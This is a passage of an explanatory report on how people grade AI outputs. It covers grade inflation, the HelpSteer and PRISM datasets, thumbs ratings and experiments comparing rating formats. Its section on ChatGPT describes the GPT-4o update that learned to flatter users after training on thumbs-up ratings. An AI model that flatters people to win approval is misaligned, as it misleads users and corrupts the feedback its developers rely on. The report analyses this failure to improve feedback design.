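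In March 2015 the labour platform announced that it would publish each worker's average private score. It updated the average only after five new scores, so workers could not tell which employer had given which score. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, but a low score could now hurt a worker's chances of getting work. Scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Across about 900,000 jobs, the gap between actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale.

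The effect is small, about 8% of the gap's standard deviation, but the gap kept widening over the following months. It supports reluctance to do harm as the explanation over fear of retaliation, since the platform had removed most of the reasons to fear retaliation. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that workers put more pressure on employers by telling them how much the scores now mattered.

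When people rate an AI output, $\Delta w$ is zero because no worker loses pay, so even a small benefit from honesty makes an honest low grade worthwhile. Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation in product ratings for the same reason, and note that average grades on Amazon have tended to fall over time. The high grades that Bansal and colleagues collected for chatbot answers must therefore have a cause other than reluctance to harm a worker, such as good answers, lenient thresholds or haste. Human contractors write the answers in some training data, and raters who knew this could become reluctant again.

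Other people's grades can also create social pressure, even when a low grade would harm no one. In Karaman's study of hotel guests, some saw the existing average before posting a public grade, and they were more likely than the others to post a grade that differed from their private one. Among guests who had privately given a 2 out of 10, 60% of those who saw the average posted the equivalent single star, compared with 96% of those who did not. Karaman attributes the difference to conformity. But the hotel group had also filled in the converted grade for guests who did not see the average, so some of them may have left it unchanged out of convenience. A developer can prevent conformity by hiding other people's grades until a rater has finished.

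A low grade can also take more effort to give. Quartz reports that Uber decided to make passengers explain any grade below five stars. A form that asks annotators to justify only their low grades would also make those grades more work, and would push annotators in a hurry towards the top of the scale even if they felt no sympathy for anyone. Wording matters too. In a field experiment on a labour platform, new labels for the answers spread the grades out.

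### From stars to thumbs at YouTube and Netflix

YouTube replaced its five stars with thumbs up and down in 2010, after finding that an overwhelming share of its ratings were five stars. Netflix made the same change in 2017 and reported that people gave many more ratings with thumbs. YouTube's data was about which ratings people gave and Netflix's was about how many, and neither decision proves that people cannot use a five-grade scale.

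YouTube's ratings had ceiling compression. Viewers chose which videos to watch and rate, so selection could have produced the 5s even if every viewer applied sensible thresholds. Whatever the cause, replacing five grades with thumbs would lose little detail. Under the efficiency figures for normally distributed judgements, thumbs with a 90/10 split need only about 4% more ratings to match five grades with 90% of ratings at the top.

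Netflix stood to lose more information by replacing its five-star scale with thumbs. It was one of the platforms where Schoenmueller and colleagues found less than 30% of ratings at the ends of the scale, so its members were using the middle. If its five grades had been well placed, thumbs would have needed 44% more ratings to convey as much about a title with an even split between up and down, and about 2.7 times as many for a title with a 90/10 split. Thumbs could still have been the better choice, because Netflix wanted to predict each member's taste, and a member who rates twice as many films reveals more about that taste. In 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs-up, which restored a distinction between liking a title and loving it.

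An AI developer can make the same comparison by randomly showing stars to some users and thumbs to others. Comparing the number of ratings per thousand answers shows how much thumbs increase participation, and the spread of the star ratings shows how much detail thumbs would remove. The developer would also need to check who gives the additional ratings. The ratings become more representative if thumbs mainly attract people without strong opinions, but if the extra clicks come from people who already rated often, those few users count for more.

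## Grades in AI feedback datasets and products

People who grade AI outputs for public datasets regularly use middle grades, although on some questions most of their answers fall towards one end of the scale. Much of the evidence comes from HelpSteer, a series of datasets that the chip maker Nvidia publishes for training reward models, and from PRISM, a project led by researchers at the University of Oxford. The newer HelpSteer datasets combine several people's judgements into each published grade, so learning about individual raters requires some calculation.

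### Ratings on five grades

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 21,362 chatbot answers, two for each prompt. Nvidia recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data. The annotators graded each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. At least three people graded each answer, and two more graded it if the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness.

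The mean and standard deviation of the published grades limit how many can be at the ends of the scale. For a whole-number grade $g$ from 0 to 4, the product $g(4-g)$ is 0 at either end, 3 for a grade of 1 or 3, and 4 for a grade of 2. If the grades have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average of this product is

$$4m - m^2 - s^2$$

For helpfulness, this comes to 1.64. The middle grades therefore make up between 41% of the total (1.64/4, if they were all 2s) and 55% (1.64/3, if they were all 1s and 3s). The table gives limits calculated in the same way for all five attributes, along with similar limits for the highest grade.

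| Attribute | Mean | Standard deviation | Share with the highest grade | Share with the three middle grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 31–54% | 41–55% |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 38–58% | 36–49% |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 69–73% | 27–30% |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | at most 5% | at least 85% |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | at most 10% | at least 85% |

If raters used all five grades equally, 60% of ratings would fall in the middle three. Helpfulness and correctness have a smaller share there, but their ratings are far from collapsing to the endpoints. Coherence ratings are compressed toward the top of the scale. Complexity and verbosity ratings cluster in the middle, which is natural because most answers are neither very long nor very short.

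The coherence figures are probably high because most of the answers really were coherent. A habit of giving top grades can't explain them, because the same annotators spread out their helpfulness grades for the same answers. Average coherence was 3.30 in the original HelpSteer, where all the answers came from a single older model. It later rose to 3.64, which Wang and colleagues attribute to stronger models.

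The ceiling also affects measures of agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, was 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence after filtering. When about seven in ten answers have the top grade, annotators would often agree by chance, so a low kappa does not prove that they were careless.

Middle grades for helpfulness became less common between the two datasets. The same calculation gives a share of 61% to 81% for the original HelpSteer, in which one person graded each answer. Careful raters would use the ends of the scale more often in the newer dataset, so the decline is not necessarily a sign of growing compression. The newer answers came from a wider range of models, and annotators graded the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which Nvidia introduced so that the grades would better reflect the gap between them.

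Nvidia kept the three annotations that agreed most for each answer, then dropped answers whose helpfulness grades still differed by more than two points. This removed any answer with both a 0 and a 4, so the middle grades in the published data must come from people who chose middle grades, not from averaging opposite extremes. But Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations, and the people who made them may have used the scale differently.

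### Preferences from −3 to +3

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the same annotators also compared the two answers to each prompt, on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better"). The scale had no tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, but annotators could declare both answers invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers labelled each pair with the average of the three judgements closest to one another, rounded to a whole number.

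| Combined label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0, no overall preference | 22% |
| −1 or +1, slightly better | 33% |
| −2 or +2, better | 28% |
| −3 or +3, much better | 17% |

The first two rows come directly from the paper's percentages. The last two come from the labels' standard deviation of 1.72, which only one split between 2s and 3s would produce.

Combined labels of 0 come from disagreement, because no annotator could choose 0. The researchers discarded any pair whose three closest judgements were more than two points apart, so a 0 can arise only when all the retained annotators chose "slightly better" but disagreed about which answer was better. A combined label of −1 or +1 requires at least two of the three to have chosen "slightly better". At least 44% of the retained individual judgements were therefore slight preferences, compared with 33% if annotators had used all six positions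 equally. The annotators leaned towards the middle of the scale, the opposite of endpoint collapse.

In 93% of pairs where annotators had a strong preference, the two helpfulness grades were three or four points apart. The annotators gave the grades and preferences in the same sitting, so this shows that they were self-consistent, not that they were right. Annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness grades, so the grades lost some distinctions.

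*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale for 40,476 pairs, again with three to five annotators for each. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and each wrote a sentence or two to justify every choice. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. The pattern of labels differed between parts of the dataset.

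| Pairs | Company supplying annotators | Main source of prompts | Where the labels peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | near 0 |

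ShareGPT and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots. Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the difference within HelpSteer3. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts than those at Translated, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the answers.

Neither explanation fits all five rows. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, whose labels peak near 0, and the code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones. Scale AI could have changed its training between the two projects, or answers to coding questions could vary more in quality than answers in other languages. Giving both companies' annotators the same pairs would help show whether the company affects the labels. If it does, a developer could mistake a vendor's grading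 habits for a difference between models.

The two peaks are one step inside the ends of the scale, so they don't show endpoint collapse either. The standard deviation of 2.04 for general prompts means that at most 46% of those labels can be −3 or +3. As with the ratings, if annotators had used only the two ends, only −3s and +3s would have remained after filtering. The filter may also have reduced the number of labels near the middle. For example, it removes a pair judged −1, −1 and +2, although those judgements average 0.

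Filtering also accounts for much of the agreement in the published data. Kappa for the HelpSteer2 preferences was 0.49 before filtering. It rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept the closest three judgements and dropped the widely split pairs, and to 0.88 after they also removed the 0s. Because the final figure describes pairs selected for agreement, a developer who collects a single judgement per pair should expect agreement closer to 0.49.

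### The PRISM slider

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to participants, so they couldn't round it to a number like 75, one of the milder habits described earlier. They earned £9 an hour and received no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

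Each reply has only one rater, the person who wrote the prompt. Up to four models replied to the first message, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation. Participants could therefore keep a model by scoring it above the others, and gained nothing by moving the slider to the end.

Kirk and colleagues released the raw score of every reply, about 45 per participant, so anyone can count how often a given person used the ends of the slider. They also found that participants scored two replies from the same model closer together than replies from different models. Same-model replies, which participants compared after the first turn, were more alike in style and content, so the closer scores are one sign that distances on the slider had meaning.

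Response style alone cannot explain the pattern, because scores depend strongly on what people are judging. Before the conversations, participants also used a similar slider to rate how important various qualities are in a chatbot. Average ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, and most people gave scores near the top. When the same people rated how important it is that a chatbot reflects their own values, the scores were nearly normally distributed, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

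After each conversation, participants rated particular qualities of the model they had scored highest, and these ratings clustered even closer to 100. This is ceiling compression, but participants had just picked that model as the best of up to four, so a developer who looked only at these ratings would overestimate how satisfied people were with chatbots in general. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to train personalised models because few other datasets link ratings to detailed profiles of the raters.

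### Inconsistent ratings and compressed ratings

One PRISM participant rated the same exchange three times, giving scores of 10, 50 and 100. The prompt was "Hello", and the chatbot offered to help. The scores covered nearly the whole scale but gave almost no information about the reply. A rater who clicks 100 every time has the opposite problem, because their scores are consistent but compressed. Averaging repeated ratings can reduce random inconsistency, but not compression.

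*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a search for contradictory ratings in PRISM. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. They judged that in 25 of these the rater probably had no real preference, usually because the exchange was a greeting or a plain fact. In another 14, the rater could reasonably have focused on different things each time. For example, one participant gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and then a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

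The researchers selected only contradictions of at least 15 points, so these 44 illustrate inconsistency but don't measure how common it is. The largest gap was 90 points. A rater who used only the two ends of the slider and changed their mind would produce a gap of 99 points, so none of the 44 fits that pattern.

The paper's estimates of how often PRISM ratings are inconsistent are harder to interpret. The main table lists 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. At the same similarity threshold, an appendix counts 24,138 out of 43,933, or 55%. The claim that a typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar pairs fits the second count. But the researchers looked for similar prompts, and up to four models answered each opening prompt, so many of the 43,933 pairs may be different answers to the same question, which a careful rater should score differently.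 Even among the 136 pairs, only 65 had identical answers.

PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, avoids this problem because it has no answers to compare. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. The wording clearly changed some people's ratings a great deal. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The percentages could be quite different for other prompts, since there were only three pairs.

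#### How the researchers identified inconsistent annotators

To compare whole annotators, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They then calculated a ratio for each person and theme with at least five ratings:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

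Each random set contains as many ratings as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means the person treats prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to their ratings.

Dividing by the person's own variance helps separate inconsistency from compression. If one annotator's scores are half as far apart as another's, both variances are a quarter as large and the ratio is the same. Someone who gives 100 to every prompt on one theme and 0 to every prompt on another has a ratio of 0 for both themes, so a rater can use only the endpoints of the scale and still count as consistent. If a person gives every prompt the same score, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined.

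The ratio also measures how uniformly annotators treat a theme, which is only partly a matter of reliability. A theme can include both mild and severe prompts, and a careful annotator who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who condemns everything on the theme.

#### What filtering did to harm ratings

Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the other annotators did. The paper's abstract attributes this 13-point shift, mentioned earlier, to filtering, but the analysis compares the two halves of the group. If both halves contribute the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

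Filtering also changed some verdicts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the majority verdict for 17 prompts compared with drawing from the whole group, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. It is unclear how these counts produce the 18.6% of changed verdicts mentioned earlier. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while 17 and 11 together are 18.6% of about 150. If the paper's percentage combines both counts, removing inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts.

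Because the ratings are binarised, a prompt whose typical rating moves from 48 to 52 changes from harmless to harmful, while one that moves from 60 to 90 keeps its verdict. The share of flipped verdicts therefore depends partly on how many prompts are near the dividing line, and can't be read as the share of ratings that were wrong.

The results also do not establish that the filtered verdicts are better. Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so filtering them out also removes many of the more lenient annotators. The researchers found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, and they left open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

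As a fairly cheap check, the researchers recommend showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating, and repeating 5% adds 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar budget. The repeated ratings would measure how often each annotator changes their mind and how many grades that person uses. For greetings and other routine exchanges, the researchers suggest asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

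### Thumbs in ChatGPT

Users of chat products usually have less to fill in than paid annotators. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, in spring 2025 the company tested promising models before release by giving them to a small number of ChatGPT users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. For the 25 April update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, it also added thumbs ratings from users to training as an extra reward signal.

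The updated model flattered people. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI withdrew it after users complained, and that the company described its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Thumbs ratings were probably not the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have caused the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the problem more directly to overtraining on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's account is more cautious and comes from the people who could examine the training runs, but they did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs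 ratings.

OpenAI's explanation, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), is that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward model gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer wins on the main score alone, but if the developer adds the two scores together, the flattering answer wins by 1.3 to 1.1. With the main model's scores unchanged, the flattering answer wins whenever the thumbs score has more than half the weight of the main score.

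The tests before release could not reliably catch this problem because they used some of the same evidence as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs up should do well in a test that counts them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company launched it because of positive results from users.

Star ratings would not necessarily have helped, because a user who enjoys flattery can give five stars as easily as a thumbs up, and the finer scale would then measure that enjoyment more precisely. The separate grades in HelpSteer2 address this problem better, because an annotator can mark an answer as pleasant to read but incorrect. OpenAI considers a thumbs down useful because it usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs up is more ambiguous, since it could mean that the answer was correct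 or kind, or just that the user was in a good mood.

The share of positive votes is also a poor measure of how many users are satisfied, because users choose when to vote, as they do with online reviews. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to vote as satisfied ones, most votes will be negative even when 70% of users like the answer.

After the episode, OpenAI promised to change how it collects feedback and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A rating given right after reading can't measure that, whether it is a thumbs up or down or a score on a hundred-point slider. A user who acts on bad but encouraging advice may regret it weeks later, so the developer would have to ask again or look at what the user did next.

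## Experiments on rating formats and instructions

A new rating form can change the distribution of grades without providing any new information about the answers. If annotators who used to give mostly 5s start using every grade equally, they may be reporting distinctions that the old form hid, or choosing between a 4 and a 5 at random. Researchers can check whether raters give an output the same grade when they see it again, whether the grades agree with an outside criterion, and whether they distinguish more of the systems being compared. A slower form also has to improve the data more than the extra ratings a developer could have collected with the old form in the same time.

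### The number of grades

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, about a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions, such as how clean it was and how prompt the service was, on eleven different scales. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 grades, and on the other, people wrote a number from 0 to 100. The scales came in random order, and 129 people filled in the questionnaire again one to three weeks later.

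In the table, retest reliability is the correlation between a person's answers on the two occasions. Agreement is the correlation between a person's answers and their overall rating of the shop or restaurant, from 0 to 100. The last two columns show how people rated each scale, out of 100.

| Grades | Retest reliability | Agreement with overall rating | "Quick to use" | "Allowed you to express your feelings" |
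|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman recommend scales with seven, nine or ten grades and consider the popularity of five-grade scales less justified. Their significance tests only weakly support this preference. The five-grade scale was not significantly less reliable on the retest than any longer scale, and no two scales differed significantly in their agreement with the overall rating.

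The experiment also makes short scales look better than they are. To measure agreement, Preston and Colman added up each person's answers to the five questions, so even a two-grade scale could produce six different totals. The two-grade totals explained 69% of the variation in the overall ratings, compared with 79% for the 101-point totals. A developer who asks only one question about each answer would probably lose more information. Each person also gave the overall rating in the same questionnaire, so it is not a fully independent criterion. Someone who favours high numbers would do so in both places.

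People may not be able to use very long scales consistently. Retest reliability was significantly lower with a 101-point scale than with eight- or nine-point scales, though the 101-point scale was also the only one on which people wrote a number instead of circling one. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, advise using four to seven points and warn that offering more points than people can tell apart may add measurement error.

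### Sliders and fixed grades

With a slider, raters don't have to round their judgments to the nearest grade. Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, compared a slider on an unmarked line, recorded as 0 to 100, with a scale of seven labelled grades. In three experiments, eight linguistics students each rated 112 descriptions of images. In another three, 22 university staff each rated 22 weather forecasts. Some texts came from computer programs and others from people. Separate groups used the slider and the grades, and one group for each type of text did the whole task twice.

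The two formats gave nearly the same results. After Belz and Kow averaged the scores for each program or group of human writers, slider scores and grades correlated at about 0.95 on all four rated qualities. Of 166 possible differences, 73 were significant with the slider and 69 with the grades.

For the image descriptions, Belz and Kow also had an outside measure of clarity, which was how accurately other people had picked out the right image from each description. Ratings on the seven-grade scale had a correlation of 0.91 with this accuracy. Slider ratings had a correlation of 0.87 the first time and 0.93 when the same raters repeated the task, so repeating the task made more difference than changing the format.

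Belz and Kow's raters strongly preferred the slider, which might matter for people who rate all day. But the slider adds little information beyond what seven grades provide, as expected from the efficiency figures for well-placed grades. It doesn't prevent compression either, since a rater can rate every good answer 95. It could even cause ratings to cluster around the pointer's starting position. Belz and Kow's pointer started in the middle, so a hurried rater could barely move it. A developer can avoid this by showing no pointer until the rater clicks on the line.

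### Labels that state what a grade means

When a scale uses only numbers, raters have to decide for themselves what earns a 5. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a randomised trial on an online labour market, where employers tend to give inflated ratings to the people they hire. The platform added a question to its feedback form and varied the wording and the answer choices. The top grade made up 80.6% of answers when the choices were numbers, but at most 35.8% when they were verbal labels.

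That change removes many ties. Two ratings picked at random would both be the top grade 65% of the time with numbers, but at most 13% of the time with verbal labels. Garg and Johari tested whether the new distinctions were meaningful by checking whether employers later rehired the worker. By that criterion, verbal labels did about 31% better than numbers. Rehiring is more convincing evidence than a wider spread, but it is not fully independent, because the employer who gave the rating also decided whether to rehire.

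The labels were positively skewed, meaning most described degrees of good work. The same kind of label did worst in another of Garg and Johari's tests, in which people rated essays that experts had scored. A likely explanation is that grades are most useful at the levels of quality where the outputs fall. If most freelancers do good work, a scale for rating them needs several grades for good work, but a scale for essays that include many poor ones needs grades at the lower end too.

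A developer should therefore look at some answers before writing the labels. For a strong chatbot, "bad, poor, fair, good, excellent" may leave three of the five grades almost unused. Raters may also avoid labels that sound harsh, as French voters did with −1 for minor candidates. Better labels may help less with AI outputs than with freelancers, because raters are less reluctant to give a chatbot a low grade.

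### Reference answers and vignettes

Even with good labels, raters can apply different standards. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), on evaluating computer-written text, notes that training and precise guidelines reduce these differences but may not remove them. A reference answer gives all raters the same point of comparison. In magnitude estimation, for example, raters see a reference text with a fixed score, such as 100, and give 200 to a text that seems twice as good or 50 to one that seems half as good.

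This scale has no top grade, so ratings can't cluster there. But it is unclear what it means for one explanation of a tax rule to be twice as good as another, and the reference score might influence the ratings. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) describes a test for this influence in which some crowd workers scored chatbot replies relative to a fixed value of 100 and others relative to an automatically calculated value. A developer could also give different raters different references and check whether the ranking of the outputs changes.

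Anchoring vignettes are example answers that every rater grades along with the real ones. Suppose two examples have qualities of 3 and 7 on a line from 0 to 10, and a new answer has a quality of 5. Ana, the rater from earlier who uses the whole scale, gives the examples a 2 and a 4, and the new answer a 3. A rater whose thresholds are all two points lower gives the examples a 3 and a 5, and the new answer a 4. Their grades for the new answer differ, but both raters place it between the examples.

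Ben, who gives his top grade to anything above 2, gives all three a 5. The developer can tell from the vignettes that Ben has compressed the scale, but can't use them to recover the distinctions he left out. The vignettes are therefore most useful before the main task, when the developer can still show Ben the two examples side by side and explain why they deserve different grades.

### Rating outputs side by side

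Raters who see several outputs together don't have to remember a standard from one screen to the next. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tested this with 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Three crowd workers rated each output with one of three methods:

- a scale with six grades
- magnitude estimation against a reference text
- RankME, which combines magnitude estimation with a relative ranking of all the systems' outputs

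They also varied whether workers judged quality, naturalness and informativeness in one task or in separate tasks. The table shows agreement between workers as an intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Method | Quality, asked with the other criteria | Quality, asked alone | Naturalness, asked alone | Informativeness, asked alone |
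|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six grades | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Reference text | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| RankME | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

RankME produced the most agreement when workers judged each criterion alone. It was also the only one of the three methods to put all three systems in a clear order of overall quality. But asking about quality separately improved agreement at least as much as changing the method. With six grades, asking separately raised agreement from 0.02 to 0.41, and switching to RankME then raised it to 0.68. A developer who asks about helpfulness, accuracy and tone on one screen might gain more by splitting up the questions than by redesigning the scale.

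Splitting the criteria didn't always help: for informativeness, agreement on the six-grade scale was 0.93 when workers judged all the criteria together and 0.78 when they judged it alone. Novikova and colleagues also had no outside standard to check the ratings against, so their results show where workers agreed more but not whether the ratings were right. Workers could agree, for example, because they all preferred longer sentences.

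Most of the benefit seems to come from the order of the outputs, not their exact scores. When Novikova and colleagues reduced the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and analysed them with a method designed for ranking game players, they got the same order of systems on all three criteria. In earlier experiments, Belz and Kow (2010) compared rating scales with judgements of which of two texts was better and by how much. The pairwise judgements gave better agreement between raters, better self-consistency and more significant differences between systems.

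Side-by-side rating can still fail to separate systems that are close in quality. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports a contest in which crowd workers used RankME to rate five outputs at a time. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), they judged 20 systems and a baseline. The organisers collected 2,979 of these rankings for quality, which gave almost 30,000 pairwise comparisons, but 11 of the 21 systems still fell into a single cluster, within which the organisers could not rank them. Finer scores would not have separated these systems if their outputs were about equally good.

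### Best–worst choices and budgets of points

Instead of scoring each answer, raters can pick the best and worst of a small set. If Ana sees answers A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, she has ordered five of the six pairs with two clicks, leaving only B and C uncompared. An answer's score is then the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst.

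Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared this method with a rating scale in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017). When annotators judged how positive or negative words and phrases were, best–worst choices gave more reliable scores from the same number of annotations. The method is harder to apply to AI outputs, because a rater can read four phrases in seconds but may need ten minutes to read four long answers. The choices also don't show whether an answer meets any absolute standard, since a rater has to pick a best answer even when all four are dangerous.

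Budgets limit exaggeration by requiring people to spend more to express stronger opinions. In quadratic voting, a person might receive 100 credits to divide among several proposals, and casting $v$ votes on one proposal costs $v^2$ credits. The first vote on a proposal costs 1 credit and the tenth costs 19, so a person can cast ten votes on one proposal or five on each of four, but cannot take an extreme position on everything.

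*Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (Quarfoot et al., 2017) compared quadratic voting with an ordinary survey scale. Survey answers clustered at the ends of the scale, whereas quadratic votes formed something closer to a bell curve. This difference is weak evidence that quadratic voting gives better information, because extreme votes use more credits and would be rarer even if people voted carelessly. *"I Can Show What I Really Like"* (Cheng et al., 2021) used a stronger test, comparing people's answers with their behaviour when their choices had real consequences. Quadratic votes matched that behaviour more closely than survey ratings did, provided that people had enough credits.

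A budget suits a fixed list of priorities better than a stream of chatbot answers. A rater with 100 credits might cast ten votes for an excellent answer that appears with three useless ones, but only five for the same answer if all four are excellent. Each score then depends on the other answers in the batch, so a developer could not compare scores across batches.

### Ratings and direct choices for the same answers

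Bansal and colleagues, who compared 1–7 ratings with direct choices, also tested how much the format affects a language model's judgments. Their introduction gives the disagreement between formats as 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI judge, but the results table reverses these figures. The table breaks down the 500 comparisons by people as follows.

| What the two formats showed | Share of pairs |
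|---|---|
| The same winner | 27.3% |
| A tie in both | 13.3% |
| A tie in the ratings, a winner in the direct choice | 27.5% |
| A winner in the ratings, a tie in the direct choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements are pairs that tied in only one format, so outright reversals are much rarer than the 59.4% suggests. Of the pairs with tied ratings, 67% had a winner in the direct choice, although people could have answered "equal". The ratings may have hidden real differences, or people may sometimes have picked a winner for no good reason.

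Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the conflict between ratings and choices. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's direct choices and the majority choice of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and choices. Only the first comparison uses a majority of three, but the results give little reason to think that ratings and choices conflict more than two sets of choices would.

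The format had a clearer effect on which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its direct choices between answers. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People compared these picks, and randomly chosen answers from the small model, with answers from an older OpenAI model.

| How people judged the answers | Gain over random answers, reward model trained on ratings | Gain over random answers, reward model trained on choices |
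|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each reward model looked better when people judged its picks in the format it was trained on. However, the 0.7-point lead in the bottom row could easily be due to chance in a test of 553 instructions, so the evidence that ratings favour the ratings-trained model is weak. There is clearer evidence that direct choices showed an advantage for the choice-trained model that ratings did not. A developer who tests a new feedback format should therefore evaluate the results in more than one format, or against a criterion that uses neither ratings nor direct choices.

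### The case for yes or no

Some practitioners prefer yes-or-no questions to rating scales. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), a hamel.dev FAQ answer about testing AI products, argues that a yes-or-no question makes a team define what counts as a failure. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. A yes-or-no question has no middle option, and it saves the time people spend debating adjacent grades.

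These are good reasons to start with yes-or-no ratings when a team doesn't yet know what a bad answer looks like, and to use them when the criterion has only two values, such as whether a program runs. The pilot study of dialogue replies described earlier found that asking only whether a reply was reasonable lost very little.

When a quality varies by degree, though, raters who disagree about where a 3 becomes a 4 can also disagree about where a fail becomes a pass. Clear definitions help with either format, and a developer can write them for five grades as well as for two. The middle grade is not always an evasion, since some answers are half right. A separate "can't judge" button would let raters report uncertainty without confusing it with mediocre quality.

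hamel.dev also claims that scales need larger samples to detect differences. The efficiency figures for well-placed grades suggest the opposite. The claim could still be true if raters used the five grades so inconsistently that the extra detail was mostly noise, but that is something to measure with repeated ratings.

The time saved by asking for yes or no instead of one of five grades depends on the task. If a rater needs 180 seconds to read and check an answer, then 2 seconds to click yes or no or 8 seconds to choose a grade, the yes-or-no rating takes 97% as long as the five-grade rating, well above the earlier break-even figure of about 69%. With the same click times and a one-line answer that takes 3 seconds to read, the totals are 5 and 11 seconds. The yes-or-no rating then takes about 45% as long, well below break-even.

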